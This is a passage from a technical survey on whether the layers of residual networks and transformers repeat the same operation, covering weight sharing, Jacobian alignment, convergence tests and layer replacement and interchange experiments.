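| Two stages, the second with one block | CIFAR-10 | 778,186 | 187,338 |
| Three stages | CIFAR-10 | 897,386 | 121,450 |
| Four stages | ImageNet | 29.1 million | 8.4 million |

They describe the shared networks as performing similarly to the ordinary ones. The two-stage network always did better with shared weights. Sharing weights in the later stages of other networks sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

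They also trained a shared network to run its first-stage block ten times, then tested it with four to 20 passes. It still performed well, and a few extra passes may even have lowered the test error slightly. The block therefore seems to make a general improvement at each pass. If it performed ten different operations in turn, stopping after four would have ruined the result.

These networks were loops by design, so they show only that a loop can do the task, not that ordinary networks learn one.

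### Refining the same features

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, give a reason to expect similar steps in ordinary networks too. They propose that within each stage of a residual network, the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks refine it. Features would then become more abstract only between stages, rather than at every layer as in the traditional view.

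On this view, a channel represents the same feature throughout a stage. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with one channel in the first stage of a 50-layer network. After the first block, six of the nine image patches that activated the channel most were shiny highlights and three were light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the channel had become more selective but still represented the same feature.

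To test the idea, they treat the value of channel i after block k, written aᵢ(k), as an estimate of a target value Aᵢ. The estimate should be right on average over many images:

average of (aᵢ(k) − Aᵢ) = 0

The blocks in a stage of a residual network may all estimate the same feature values, with an average error of zero. If this holds after two successive blocks, the second block must add zero on average. Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ImageNet network and found an average error close to zero in the first three stages. The spread of the errors also shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the feature values.

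This test is easy to pass. Batch normalisation already makes an average output near zero likely, as Greff and colleagues acknowledge. The shrinking spread may not show refinement either. If the target is the stage's final output, the error after each block is what the remaining blocks will add. Suppose six blocks each add an unrelated random change with a typical size of 1. The typical error is then √5, or about 2.2, after the first block, 2 after the second and 0 after the last, even though no block has refined anything. Blocks that do refine the same features could still each use a different operation.

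### Blocks as steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues make the idea of refinement more precise. Let loss(x) be the loss if the network's final classifier read the features x directly. Its gradient g(x) points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a block's output F(x) is small, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

loss(x + F(x)) ≈ loss(x) + ⟨F(x), g(x)⟩

Applying this to one block after another gives

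final loss ≈ loss(x₀) + ⟨F₀(x₀), g(x₀)⟩ + ⟨F₁(x₁), g(x₁)⟩ + …

Training reduces the final loss, so it favours blocks whose outputs have a negative inner product with the loss gradient. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the features of one image instead of the network's weights.

To check this, they measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of residual network. It was negative for every block and more strongly negative for the later ones. In the last block of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was about −0.1. The features there have 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, so random directions would typically give about ±0.016. The effect is real, but a cosine of −0.1 means that only 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99% could differ completely from one block to the next. Any block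 that makes a small, useful change should also have a negative cosine, whether or not another block makes the same change.

Later blocks tended to make smaller changes, most strongly in two networks that had no convolutions on the shortcuts between stages. In those two, the first block's output was up to twice as long as the stream it was added to. The difference between early and later blocks was smaller in the 110-layer network and in a wide residual network, which both had such convolutions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to compute new features and later ones to refine them. If so, repetition should occur mainly among later blocks.

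They then ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times. The signal exploded until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on the roughly 51 test images whose predicted class was closest to changing rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images. The loss on the whole test set got worse.

One test of whether late blocks do similar work is whether they can share weights. Sharing weights among the later blocks of the 110-layer network raised its error on CIFAR-100 from 27.54% to 29.94%, even with separate normalisation settings for each pass. An ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters had an error of 29.66%, so the shared network did no better despite running 72 more layers. This is evidence against pure repetition, because the separate weights in the ordinary 110-layer network must have done something that one repeated block couldn't learn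 to do.

### Comparing blocks by their Jacobians

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, examine how small changes in each block's input affect its output. A block's residual Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of its added output F(x) with respect to its input x. The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the a-th number in F(x) changes with the b-th number in x. J excludes the shortcut, since it only copies the input.

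The Jacobian depends only on the function that the block computes, so reordering the hidden channels leaves it unchanged. The formula for a block with two fully connected layers shows why. If uₐ holds the weights leading into hidden unit a and vₐ the weights leading out of it, then, leaving out normalisation,

J = Σₐ dₐ vₐ uₐᵀ

where dₐ is 1 if the unit's input to the ReLU is positive and 0 otherwise. Neither reordering the hidden units nor rescaling their incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions changes this sum. Blocks A and B from the first example, whose weights had a cosine of 0, therefore have the same Jacobian. When both numbers in the stream are positive, its rows are (−1, 1) and (1, 1).

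For a convolutional block with 64 channels and a 16 × 16 feature map, the Jacobian has 16,384 rows and as many columns. To find the main effects in such a large matrix, Li and Papyan use the singular value decomposition, which splits it into simple parts:

J = s₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + s₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors q₁, q₂ and so on are perpendicular input directions of length 1, and the left singular vectors p₁, p₂ and so on are the corresponding output directions. If the input changes a little along q₁, the output changes s₁ times as much along p₁. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on are ordered from largest to smallest.

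For example, the matrix with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32) turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.4), which has the same direction and half the length. It turns the perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) into zero. Its first singular value is therefore 0.5, with p₁ = q₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and its second is 0.

### Residual alignment

Li and Papyan trained fully connected and convolutional residual networks on five image datasets and found a pattern that they call residual alignment. It has four properties:

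1. As an image passes through the blocks, its features move along a straight line in equal steps.
2. The leading singular vectors of different blocks point in the same directions, and each block's leading input directions match its output directions.
3. In fully connected networks, the Jacobian has at most as many significant directions as there are classes.
4. The largest singular value falls in inverse proportion to depth, so it is about 1/i for block i.

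To test the second property, they took the 30 leading singular vectors of block j and computed pₐᵀ Jᵢ qᵦ for each output direction pₐ and input direction qᵦ. Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of another block i. If the two blocks have the same leading directions, the 30 × 30 table has large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. In a 34-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the table had a clear diagonal for almost every pair of blocks with the same resolution. Exchanging the input and output directions gave the same pattern.

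The first property follows from the others in a simple case with two classes. Suppose each block is linear and has a single significant direction u, with block i having the Jacobian (1/i) u uᵀ. Let c be the component of the starting features along u. Block 1 multiplies this component by 1 + 1, block 2 by 1 + 1/2 and block 3 by 1 + 1/3, so it grows from c to 2c, 3c and 4c. Each block therefore adds c in the same direction.

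This is repetition in a strong sense, but it differs slightly from what a loop of identical linear blocks would do. If every block multiplied the component by 1.5, it would grow from c to 1.5c, 2.25c and 3.38c, in increasingly large steps. A loop with separate normalisation for each pass could produce equal steps, because normalisation divides by a larger standard deviation each time as the stream grows. The same convolution weights could then act with a strength of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3.

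Li and Papyan's controls indicate that training produces the alignment and that shortcuts are necessary for it. Before training, the Jacobians of different blocks were not aligned. In networks trained without shortcuts, each block's Jacobian matched only its own singular vectors. This comparison used eight blocks because networks with 16 blocks and no shortcuts failed to train. In networks trained on four, six, eight or ten classes, the number of aligned directions grew with the number of classes. Stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, strengthened the alignment.

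The convolutional networks were trained with an unusually high weight decay of 0.1, whereas 0.0001 to 0.0005 is typical for residual networks. Li and Papyan write that this strengthens alignment without harming accuracy, which they find is close to that in an earlier study. Their convolutional networks with two resolutions reached 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.6% on CIFAR-100.

Their theory, which treats the Jacobians as free matrices and penalises their size, helps explain why the penalty matters. If two blocks each have a singular value of 0.5 and act in the same direction, they multiply the features' component in that direction by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If they act in perpendicular directions, the penalty is the same, but each component is multiplied by only 1.5. A strong penalty therefore favours alignment, and networks trained with ordinary weight decay may be less aligned.

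The alignment also covers only part of what a block does. Thirty directions are fewer than 0.2% of the 16,384 in a convolutional block of the size above. Li and Papyan measured the Jacobians on training images, and on the boundary between classes they observed exponential growth instead. In their 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value followed the 1/i rule only in roughly the later blocks.

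Jacobians can also differ when the weights are identical, because each block receives its own input. If block A is applied twice, starting from (1, 0), only the first hidden channel is active on the first pass, so changes to the input along (1, 0) change the output along (−1, 1). Only the second channel is active on the second pass, so changes to the input along (0, 1) change the output along (1, 1). The two input directions are perpendicular, and so are the two output directions, even though both passes apply the same function. Alignment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two blocks to repeat one function.

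### Whether the features settle

An iterative method in mathematics repeats a step and also converges, meaning that extra steps leave a finished answer nearly unchanged. In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) tested whether ordinary residual networks do both. An earlier version of the study was titled "Evidence against implicitly recurrent computations".

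They trained six copies of a 101-layer network with three stages of 16 blocks each on CIFAR-10. They then altered the networks in three ways and summarised the resulting errors in three indices.

| Index | Alteration | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Skip the rest of a stage after a given block | 1 if the first block already gives the final error, 0 if all blocks give chance-level errors | Error fell smoothly from block to block |
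| Recurrence | Drop one block | 1 if dropping any block does as much harm as dropping the last | Close to 1 |
| Divergence | Apply the last block of a stage up to 16 more times | 0 if the extra passes do no harm | High, though lowest in the first stage |

The features approached their final values smoothly but didn't stay there. Lippl and colleagues conclude that ordinary training doesn't produce an iterative, convergent method, although residual networks can represent one.

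The high Recurrence Index doesn't show that the blocks repeat one operation. Dropping any block except the first had a negligible effect, so these effects were all similar. Blocks that each made a different minor change would also score close to 1.

A high Divergence Index doesn't rule out repetition either. Lippl and colleagues show this by training an ordinary residual network and one with shared weights to recover two numbers that have been multiplied by 3/2 and 3/4. Both networks approached the right answer, then moved past it when the last block kept running. The shared network applied the same block repeatedly by construction, but it had learned to reach the answer after a fixed number of steps, and nothing in its training required it to stop there.

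### Pushing blocks towards equal weights

Lippl and colleagues also wanted to know whether more repetition would make networks more accurate. In ordinary training, block t moves against its own gradient Gₜ. In a loop, all the blocks move together against their average gradient Ḡ. Soft gradient coupling mixes the two:

gradient for block t = (1 − λ) Gₜ + λ Ḡ

All the blocks in a stage begin with the same weights. If λ is 1, they stay identical, and if it is 0, they train independently. For any two blocks s and t, the average gradient cancels out of the difference:

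(gradient for s) − (gradient for t) = (1 − λ)(Gₛ − Gₜ)

With λ = 0.9, two blocks therefore move apart at a tenth of the usual speed for the same gradients. If λ is below 1, the blocks can still take any weights an ordinary network can, so coupling changes only which solution training is likely to find. The common starting point also gives the blocks' hidden channels the same initial order, which should make their weights easier to compare.

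The experiments used λ = 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, along with ordinary networks whose blocks started from different weights. The networks had 8, 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage. Stronger coupling generally raised the Convergence Index and lowered the Divergence Index, but this trend didn't continue to λ = 1. Wider networks also converged faster and diverged less.

Coupling didn't improve accuracy. Error rose consistently with λ on CIFAR-10 and on Digitclutter, a task of recognising partly overlapping digits for which earlier studies had found recurrent networks helpful. With λ at 0.5 or 0.9, the increase in error was smaller in wider networks. Lippl and colleagues also tried CIFAR-100, MNIST and smaller training sets, and found no gain in performance or in how efficiently the networks learned from few examples. Coupling only the later blocks, or coupling the blocks non-uniformly, didn't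 change the overall result.

Among all the networks, those with better convergence scores were more accurate, but this was because wider networks did better on both measures. Networks of the same size showed no clear relationship between the two. The networks with λ = 0.5 had higher error than ordinary ones, even though they had as many independent weights and could have represented the same solutions.

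In a further experiment, Lippl and colleagues forced the features to settle by limiting each block's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. They kept it to at most 0.95. In one design, each block's output was added to the stage's original input instead of the running stream:

z ← x + f(z)

With shared weights, each pass then reduces the distance between any two states by at least 5%, so the features must converge to a single fixed point. A second design kept the usual residual stream, which does not guarantee this convergence.

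In both designs, the Divergence Index fell almost to zero. Error on CIFAR-10 rose, except in a fully shared network with 16 channels, which did equally well with and without the limit. Among the networks that settled, sharing more weights didn't reduce accuracy. Separate weights therefore seem to help mainly when the features can keep changing.

Lippl and colleagues caution that all four tasks were image classification, which may not need an iterative method. Tasks that require tracing long paths across an image might benefit more from one. Coupling and the Lipschitz limit may also be poor ways to encourage iteration.

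### Replacing twelve transformer layers with two

Jacobs and colleagues made the most direct attempt to rewrite an ordinary trained network as loops, with their looped image transformer. They propose that a trained transformer with many layers works in a few phases, and that one block, applied repeatedly, can replace all the layers in a phase. The replacement must reproduce the features at every layer and use the same amount of computation.

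They tested this on a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used image transformer. They computed the cosine similarity between the features at each pair of layers. An algorithm then divided the layers into consecutive groups, with high similarity within groups and low similarity between them. With two groups, the division was layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three, it was 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, and with four, the first seven layers split into 1–4 and 5–7.

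They then trained one new block for each group to imitate the original layers. In the first phase, the blocks received a mixture of the original network's features and their own outputs, with the original features gradually phased out. In the second phase, they connected all the blocks and trained them together. Training only on the original features gave just 3.9% accuracy, because the blocks never learned to handle inputs containing their own errors.

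The results below come from simple classifiers and other linear readouts attached to the fixed features.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Error in estimating distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two looped blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three looped blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four looped blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
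| DINOv2, the original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Giving the last two layers their own block raises ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. On the two tasks that require detail for every part of the image, even four looped blocks do worse than the smaller ordinary version of DINOv2, so the loops miss information that classification doesn't need.

Two checks suggest that the groups are real. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, the algorithm's divisions generally worked better than random ones. In DINOv2, swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while swapping layers between groups destroyed it.

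Looped blocks could reproduce the features of untrained transformers even better than those of trained ones, so a close match doesn't show that a network has learned to repeat an operation. Training with stochastic depth made networks easier to imitate, while overfitting to the training images made them harder to imitate.

The looped blocks also did not compute exactly the same function at each pass, because each received a learned signal giving the number of the layer it had to match. In the ablation experiment, adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. Even without the signal, a block might act differently at each step, because the norm of the features grows from layer to layer and could indicate depth. Matching every layer is still a stricter test than matching only the final result. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026), by contrast, trains a recurrent transformer to match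 only DINOv2's final features, so its intermediate steps can differ from DINOv2's.

### Which results conflict

Li and Papyan's findings fit well with those of Lippl and colleagues. If features move along a line in equal steps, as Li and Papyan found, another such step would take them past the end. Lippl and colleagues describe nearly the same motion in their small example, where the networks approach the answer at constant speed and overshoot. The two groups disagree about what counts as iterative. Li and Papyan treat this as an iterated computation because the step recurs, while Lippl and colleagues say it isn't an iterative method because the features don't settle.

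The two experiments with extra passes are also compatible. Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down the last block's output to run it 20 more times, because the signal exploded without scaling. Scaling down the output keeps the features close to their previous values, so the result doesn't show that the original block would have settled.

Studies disagree about whether the features converge within a stage. Greff and colleagues take the shrinking error as a sign that they do, but their measurements stop at the last block, where any sequence of steps would have reached its endpoint. Lippl and colleagues used a better test, applying the block again, and their results indicate that ordinary networks don't converge.

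The studies also disagree about how repetition affects accuracy. Liao and Poggio found that sharing weights could improve it, while Lippl and colleagues found that even partial coupling reduced it. The choice of which blocks to repeat may explain the difference. Liao and Poggio saw the clearest benefit when they repeated blocks only in the first stage, whereas Lippl and colleagues coupled blocks in all three. Width probably matters too. The wide networks of Savarese and Maire, with 160 to 640 channels, lost little or no accuracy from soft sharing, and Lippl and colleagues found that moderate coupling reduced accuracy less in wider networks.

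The evidence favours a limited kind of repetition in ordinary convolutional networks. Later blocks often push the features in similar directions, but separate weights still improve accuracy, and the features don't converge. Two blocks may also act similarly only because each receives the input it learned to handle. Li and Papyan measured each block's Jacobian at that block's own input, so their results can't rule this out. Testing it requires replacing one block with the other.

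## Testing whether one layer can replace another

A high similarity score, for either weights or residual Jacobians, only suggests that two layers serve the same function. Testing whether they do requires changing the network and measuring the effect.

| Intervention | What you do | What it means if the output barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Copy layer j's weights into layer i's place and leave layer j alone | Layer j's function can stand in for layer i's on the inputs that reach layer i |
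| Interchange | Swap the positions of the two layers | Their order doesn't matter |
| Deletion | Remove layer i, so that only the shortcut remains | The network can do without layer i's contribution |
| Averaging | Put the mean of the two layers' weights in both places | The two sets of weights are compatible number by number |
| Permanent tying | Make both places use one set of weights from now on, usually with further training | One set of weights can do both jobs |

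*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) uses transformers to compare all of these except tying with further training. Before further training, tying two layers gives the same network as replacing one with the other. After further training, tying is a weaker test of the original layers, because the training may have changed them to make the tying work.

### What replacement and interchange measure

Let Fᵢ(x) be what block i adds to the residual stream when its input is x. Replacing block i with a copy of block j changes that addition by Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x), while deleting block i changes it by −Fᵢ(x). If the two blocks' additions have the same length and cosine similarity c, the change from replacement is √(2 − 2c) times as long as the change from deletion.

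Replacement therefore gives a smaller error than deletion only if c is above 0.5. If the two additions are perpendicular, the error from replacement is 1.41 times as large as the error from deletion. Deletion is a useful baseline because a copy that does no better than deletion reproduces little of the missing block's effect.

Interchange is different. If block j follows block i, the pair turns x into approximately

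x + Fᵢ(x) + Fⱼ(x) + Jⱼ Fᵢ(x)

where Jⱼ is block j's residual Jacobian. In the opposite order, the last term is Jᵢ Fⱼ(x) and the rest stays the same. The effect of the swap is thus about Jᵢ Fⱼ(x) − Jⱼ Fᵢ(x), which is small if neither block responds much to what the other has added. The blocks needn't resemble each other at all.

For example, suppose one block doubles channel 1 and the next doubles channel 2. Swapping the blocks doesn't change the output. But if you replace the second block with a copy of the first, channel 1 ends up four times as large and channel 2 stays the same.

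### A protocol for convolutional networks

1. Choose blocks from the same stage whose weight tensors have the same shapes. In an ordinary network, copy the whole block, including the normalisation between its two convolutions, so that the hidden channels still match up. In a soft-shared network, you can also test single convolutions.
2. Run the test once with the copied block's own scale and shift in its first normalisation step, and once with the settings already in that place. If only the second version works, the two places can share convolutions but need separate normalisation.
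3. Recompute the normalisation means and variances on training images, throughout the network. Do the same for the unmodified network, so that the comparison is fair. Don't train any weights.
4. On held-out images, measure both the change in error and the divergence between the old and new outputs.
5. Test both directions, i into j and j into i, and report the worse result.
6. Run the same test on random pairs from the same stage, and delete each block you replace.
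7. Replace the block's weights with random weights that are equally far from the original, and repeat this with several random draws.

The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives class a the probability p(a) and the changed network gives it q(a), the divergence is

KL = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical. For two classes, a change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.037. The network still chooses the same class, so its error doesn't change. A large divergence may mean only that the network is less confident in the same answer, so you need both measures.

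For the random weights, let c now be the cosine between the weights Wᵢ and Wⱼ. Draw a random direction u of length 1 that is perpendicular to Wᵢ, and use

W′ = ‖Wⱼ‖ (c Wᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖ + √(1 − c²) u)

These weights have the same length as Wⱼ and the same cosine with Wᵢ, so putting them in layer i changes it as much as copying in Wⱼ would. If they do as little damage as Wⱼ does, the test shows only that the network tolerates changes of that size.

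WRN 28-10 has too few comparable blocks to provide many random pairs. A 110-layer residual network has 18 blocks in each stage, which gives 136 pairs per stage even after excluding the stage's first block.

### Deleting and reordering residual blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted randomly chosen blocks from a trained residual network and, in a separate experiment, shuffled its blocks. They report the results in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or moved the order further from the original. They measured the change in order with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of blocks are still in their original order. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, the error was around 0.2, so the network still classified about four in five images correctly.

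Their explanation treats the network as a collection of paths. The signal can go through each block or around it, so two blocks give four paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting one block removes half the paths. Deleting ten blocks from a 54-block network leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip). As *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out, the number of paths through exactly k blocks follows the binomial formula n!/(k!(n − k)!). With 54 blocks, about 95% of the paths therefore go through 20 to 34 blocks.

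The routes aren't truly separate, because a nonlinear block doesn't process a sum one term at a time. But the comparison with an ensemble, a group of models that pool their answers, fits the smooth rise in error. It also shows why a network can survive the deletion of a block without this being evidence that its blocks are alike, since the members of an ensemble can all be different. Suppose 54 blocks add perpendicular vectors of equal length to the stream. Deleting one block changes the total by 1/√54 of its length, or 14%, although no two blocks add similar vectors.

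If a network still works after a block is deleted, the block had little individual importance, and if it still works after a shuffle, its blocks depend only weakly on their order. Neither experiment replaced one block with a copy of another. No study appears to have done this systematically for pairs of blocks in an ordinary convolutional network, and the detailed results come from language models.

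### Every pair of layers in GPT-2-Medium

Garcia ran the replacement test on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer adds its output to a residual stream, so it plays much the same role as a residual block. For each pair, Garcia replaced each layer with the other in turn, measured how far each replacement shifted the model's next-token predictions on 100 text prompts, and kept the larger shift.

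Eighteen pairs had a divergence below 0.05, and 98 had one below 0.10. Layers 4 and 5, counting from 0, were the closest pair, with a divergence of 0.036. Nine of the ten closest pairs were among layers 4 to 8, while the first and last layers had divergences above 2 with every other layer. The ranking depended somewhat on the text. With 500 prompts from Wikipedia, layers 1 and 2 were the closest neighbours.

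The harm done by deleting layers 4 and 5 weakens Garcia's suggestion that the middle layers repeat approximately the same refinement. The table shows how much each change raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. A perplexity of 19, close to the original model's, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

| Change to GPT-2-Medium | Rise in perplexity |
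|---|---|
| Delete layer 5 | 5.1% |
| Replace layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 | 6.6% |
| Delete layer 4 | 5.6% |
| Replace layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 | 5.5% |

Even for the closest pair, replacing one layer with a copy of the other worked no better than deleting it. Deleting a single random layer lowered performance by 5.2% on average, so these two layers weren't unusually dispensable either. If damage grows with the square of the error and the direction of the error doesn't matter, these figures imply a cosine of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 between what the two layers add, which would make them related but far from the same. That range includes the mean of 0.43 that Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured directly for neighbouring layers when they folded a larger transformer.

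### Why averaging can fail when replacement works

When Garcia used the average of layers 4 and 5 in place of both, the divergence was 1.85, 51 times as high as when one layer replaced the other. A related method that merges layers by averaging raised perplexity by 677% on the same pair. Garcia concludes that the two layers compute approximately the same function with very different weights, and that a region of poor performance lies between the two sets of weights.

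But averaging can fail even for two layers that compute the same function. The small blocks A and B from the start differ only in the order of their hidden channels, and given the input (1, 0), both add (−1, 1). If you average their weights, both hidden channels receive half of each input, the second convolution's weights for the first output average to zero, and the block adds (0, 1) instead.

Merging methods therefore match the units first, as *Vanishing Feature* (2024) describes for separate networks and Verma and colleagues did within a single network. Garcia doesn't describe any matching, so the failed average is weak evidence about whether layers 4 and 5 do the same thing. It does rule out averaging them without changing them first.

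### Cloning and blending layers with dissimilar weights

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) studies both the weights of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers, and the effects of copying them. It reports the correlation between successive changes in the weights, rather than cosines between layers. For example, it compares the change from layer 1 to layer 2 with the change from layer 2 to layer 3. The correlation was about −0.50 for all seven types of weight matrix, which Wietrzykowski interprets as an oscillation in which each layer partly undoes the previous layer's change.

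There is a simpler explanation. Suppose all the weight vectors have the same length, with a cosine of r between neighbours and s between layers two apart. Multiplying out the differences gives

correlation of successive changes = (2r − s − 1)/(2 − 2r)

This equals −0.5 exactly when r = s, so completely unrelated layers, with r = s = 0, would give the same result. If the weights drifted gradually through the network, with r = 0.9 and s = 0.8 for instance, the correlation would be 0. The measurement thus suggests that neighbouring layers are no more alike than layers two apart, as you would expect if all the cosines were close to zero.

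Copying layers failed badly in this model. Wietrzykowski replaced seemingly redundant layers with a copy of a nearby important layer or a blend of several.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Multiply the weights by 0.9 | 27.0 |
| Blend of nearby layers | 31,333 |
| Clone of a nearby layer | 545,654 |
| Set the weights to zero | 969,198 |

The paper's text describes these as changes to nine layers at once, but its table labels the last three "2 layers". Either way, a clone was barely better than nothing, as you would expect if the layers had unrelated weights and did different things.

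Changing one layer at a time gave much milder results. Wietrzykowski replaced each layer with the average of its two neighbours. Perplexity rose by more than 63,000% for layer 11, but by less than 30% for 18 of the 28 layers that have two neighbours. If the neighbours' weights are unrelated to the layer's own, their average preserves nothing of it, so the experiment is closer to deleting the layer than replacing it, and shows which layers the model can do without. The figures are rough because the test set had only ten sentences.

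### Similar features don't make layers replaceable

Many studies compare what layers output instead of their weights. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). You run N inputs through the network and write one layer's features in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The other layer's features go in a table Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

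where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if no feature in one table correlates with any feature in the other, and 1 if the tables are the same up to a rotation and a change of scale. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) notes that cosine similarity, by contrast, does change under rotation. Swapping two channels leaves CKA at 1, for example, but the next layer would then read the wrong channels. Applying such measures to weights causes a similar problem. As *DOCS* (2025), a study of weight similarity in language models, points out, some of them give the same score to any two orthogonal matrices, however different they are.

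In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so the features before and after the block are similar whenever that output is relatively small, whatever the block computes. If the input has length 10 and the block adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine similarity between the features before and after is 10/√101, or about 0.995. High similarity here means that the block changed the features little, which helps predict how much deleting the block would hurt performance. It doesn't show whether another block would make the same change.

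In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) found that CKA can predict well how much damage deleting layers causes. They studied three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from sets of images. In each one, they deleted every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 runs in all, and compared the damage with the CKA between the features entering and leaving the run. In the model VGGT-Ω, the correlation between the damage and 1 − CKA was about 0.9. In two of the three models, choosing which layers to delete by CKA worked nearly as well as choosing them by measuring the damage directly.

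Replacing the deleted layers with a linear map fitted on 100 scenes also recovered accuracy. One matrix could therefore approximate much of what those layers did, but this doesn't mean that the layers resembled each other. Zhang and colleagues caution that similar representations alone don't establish functional redundancy.

CKA did worse on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model from Alibaba. Garcia removed layers that different measures selected, without retraining, and recorded how much perplexity rose.

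| How Garcia chose the layers | One layer removed | Three layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Low interchange divergence | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| At random | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Low replacement divergence | 11.2% | 48.1% |

A single choice is weak evidence against a measure. A score based on the cosine between each layer's input and output picked the same first layer as interchange, so not every comparison of features failed. In another experiment on the same model, replacement divergence was better than interchange at ranking pairs by how much their removal degraded the model, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.62, even though its top choice for removal was poor. On Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, removing one layer chosen by either replacement or interchange degraded the model by 9.2%. Removing three degraded it by about 40%, the same as a random choice.

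The divergences show more clearly that interchange doesn't test whether two layers are the same. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B that were at most three layers apart. Interchange divergence was below 0.10 for 18 pairs, but replacement divergence was never below 0.17. Layers 25 and 26, for instance, had a divergence of 0.056 when swapped and 0.334 when one replaced the other, so their order matters little, but each contributes something the other can't.

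Training seems to create this difference. In Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published checkpoints, replacement divergence between neighbours exceeded interchange divergence by an average of 0.03 before training and 0.40 afterwards. The difference also depends on how far apart the layers are. In a 16-layer transformer that Garcia trained from scratch, interchange typically did about a third as much damage as replacement for neighbouring layers, but slightly more damage than replacement for layers three apart.

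Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, trained ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. They measured how strongly each channel's activity was related to the network's margin for the correct class, and how much it overlapped with other channels in the same layer. The two properties were only weakly related, which is evidence that a channel's importance and its replaceability are separate.

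They then removed 2,720 channels one at a time. When a removal did noticeable damage, they reconstructed the missing channel as a combination of eight others from its layer. This helped in 84% of cases and typically undid about 69% of the damage. Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the other channels could reconstruct the missing one (0.42) than with the missing channel's relevance to the task (0.23). A channel can therefore matter to the answer and still be replaceable. The experiment didn't compare layers, but it suggests that one-for-one replacement tests may miss components that can be replaced only by several others together.

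### Reading the outcomes together

In the table, two layers are "alike" if the cosine between their weights is well above the controls. In an ordinary network, the cosine is measured after matching the hidden channels. Replacement works if both error and divergence stay low.

| Weights alike? | Replacement works? | Deletion does harm? | What you can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The two places use nearly the same operation, and the network needs both passes. Tie the weights and keep the loop. |
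| yes | yes | no | The weights are alike, but the network doesn't need this pass. Remove it. |
| yes | no | either | A small difference in weights matters, or the places need different normalisation. Don't tie them without further training. |
| no | yes | yes | If random pairs do worse, the layers do similar work with different weights. Copy one layer's weights into both places, but don't average them. |
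| no | yes | no | This place tolerates a wide range of changes. You have no evidence that the layers are alike, but you can remove this one. |
| no | no | either | Treat the layers as different operations. Longer runs of layers might still repeat. |

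## Using layer similarity during training

You can also use layer similarity while a network is still training, either to decide which layers should share weights or to push layers to become alike.

### Choosing groups after a trial run

Savarese and Maire chose by hand which layers could share templates. Plummer and colleagues automate this choice in a method called Shapeshifter Networks, which has three steps:

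1. Train the network briefly with one pool of parameters for all layers. The pool has only as many numbers as the largest layer needs. The method splits it into templates, and each layer mixes them with its own coefficients. This run takes 10–15% of the usual training time.
2. Sort the layers into groups by k-means clustering. This algorithm picks k centres, assigns each layer's vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
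3. Start training again from scratch, with a separate pool of parameters for each group.

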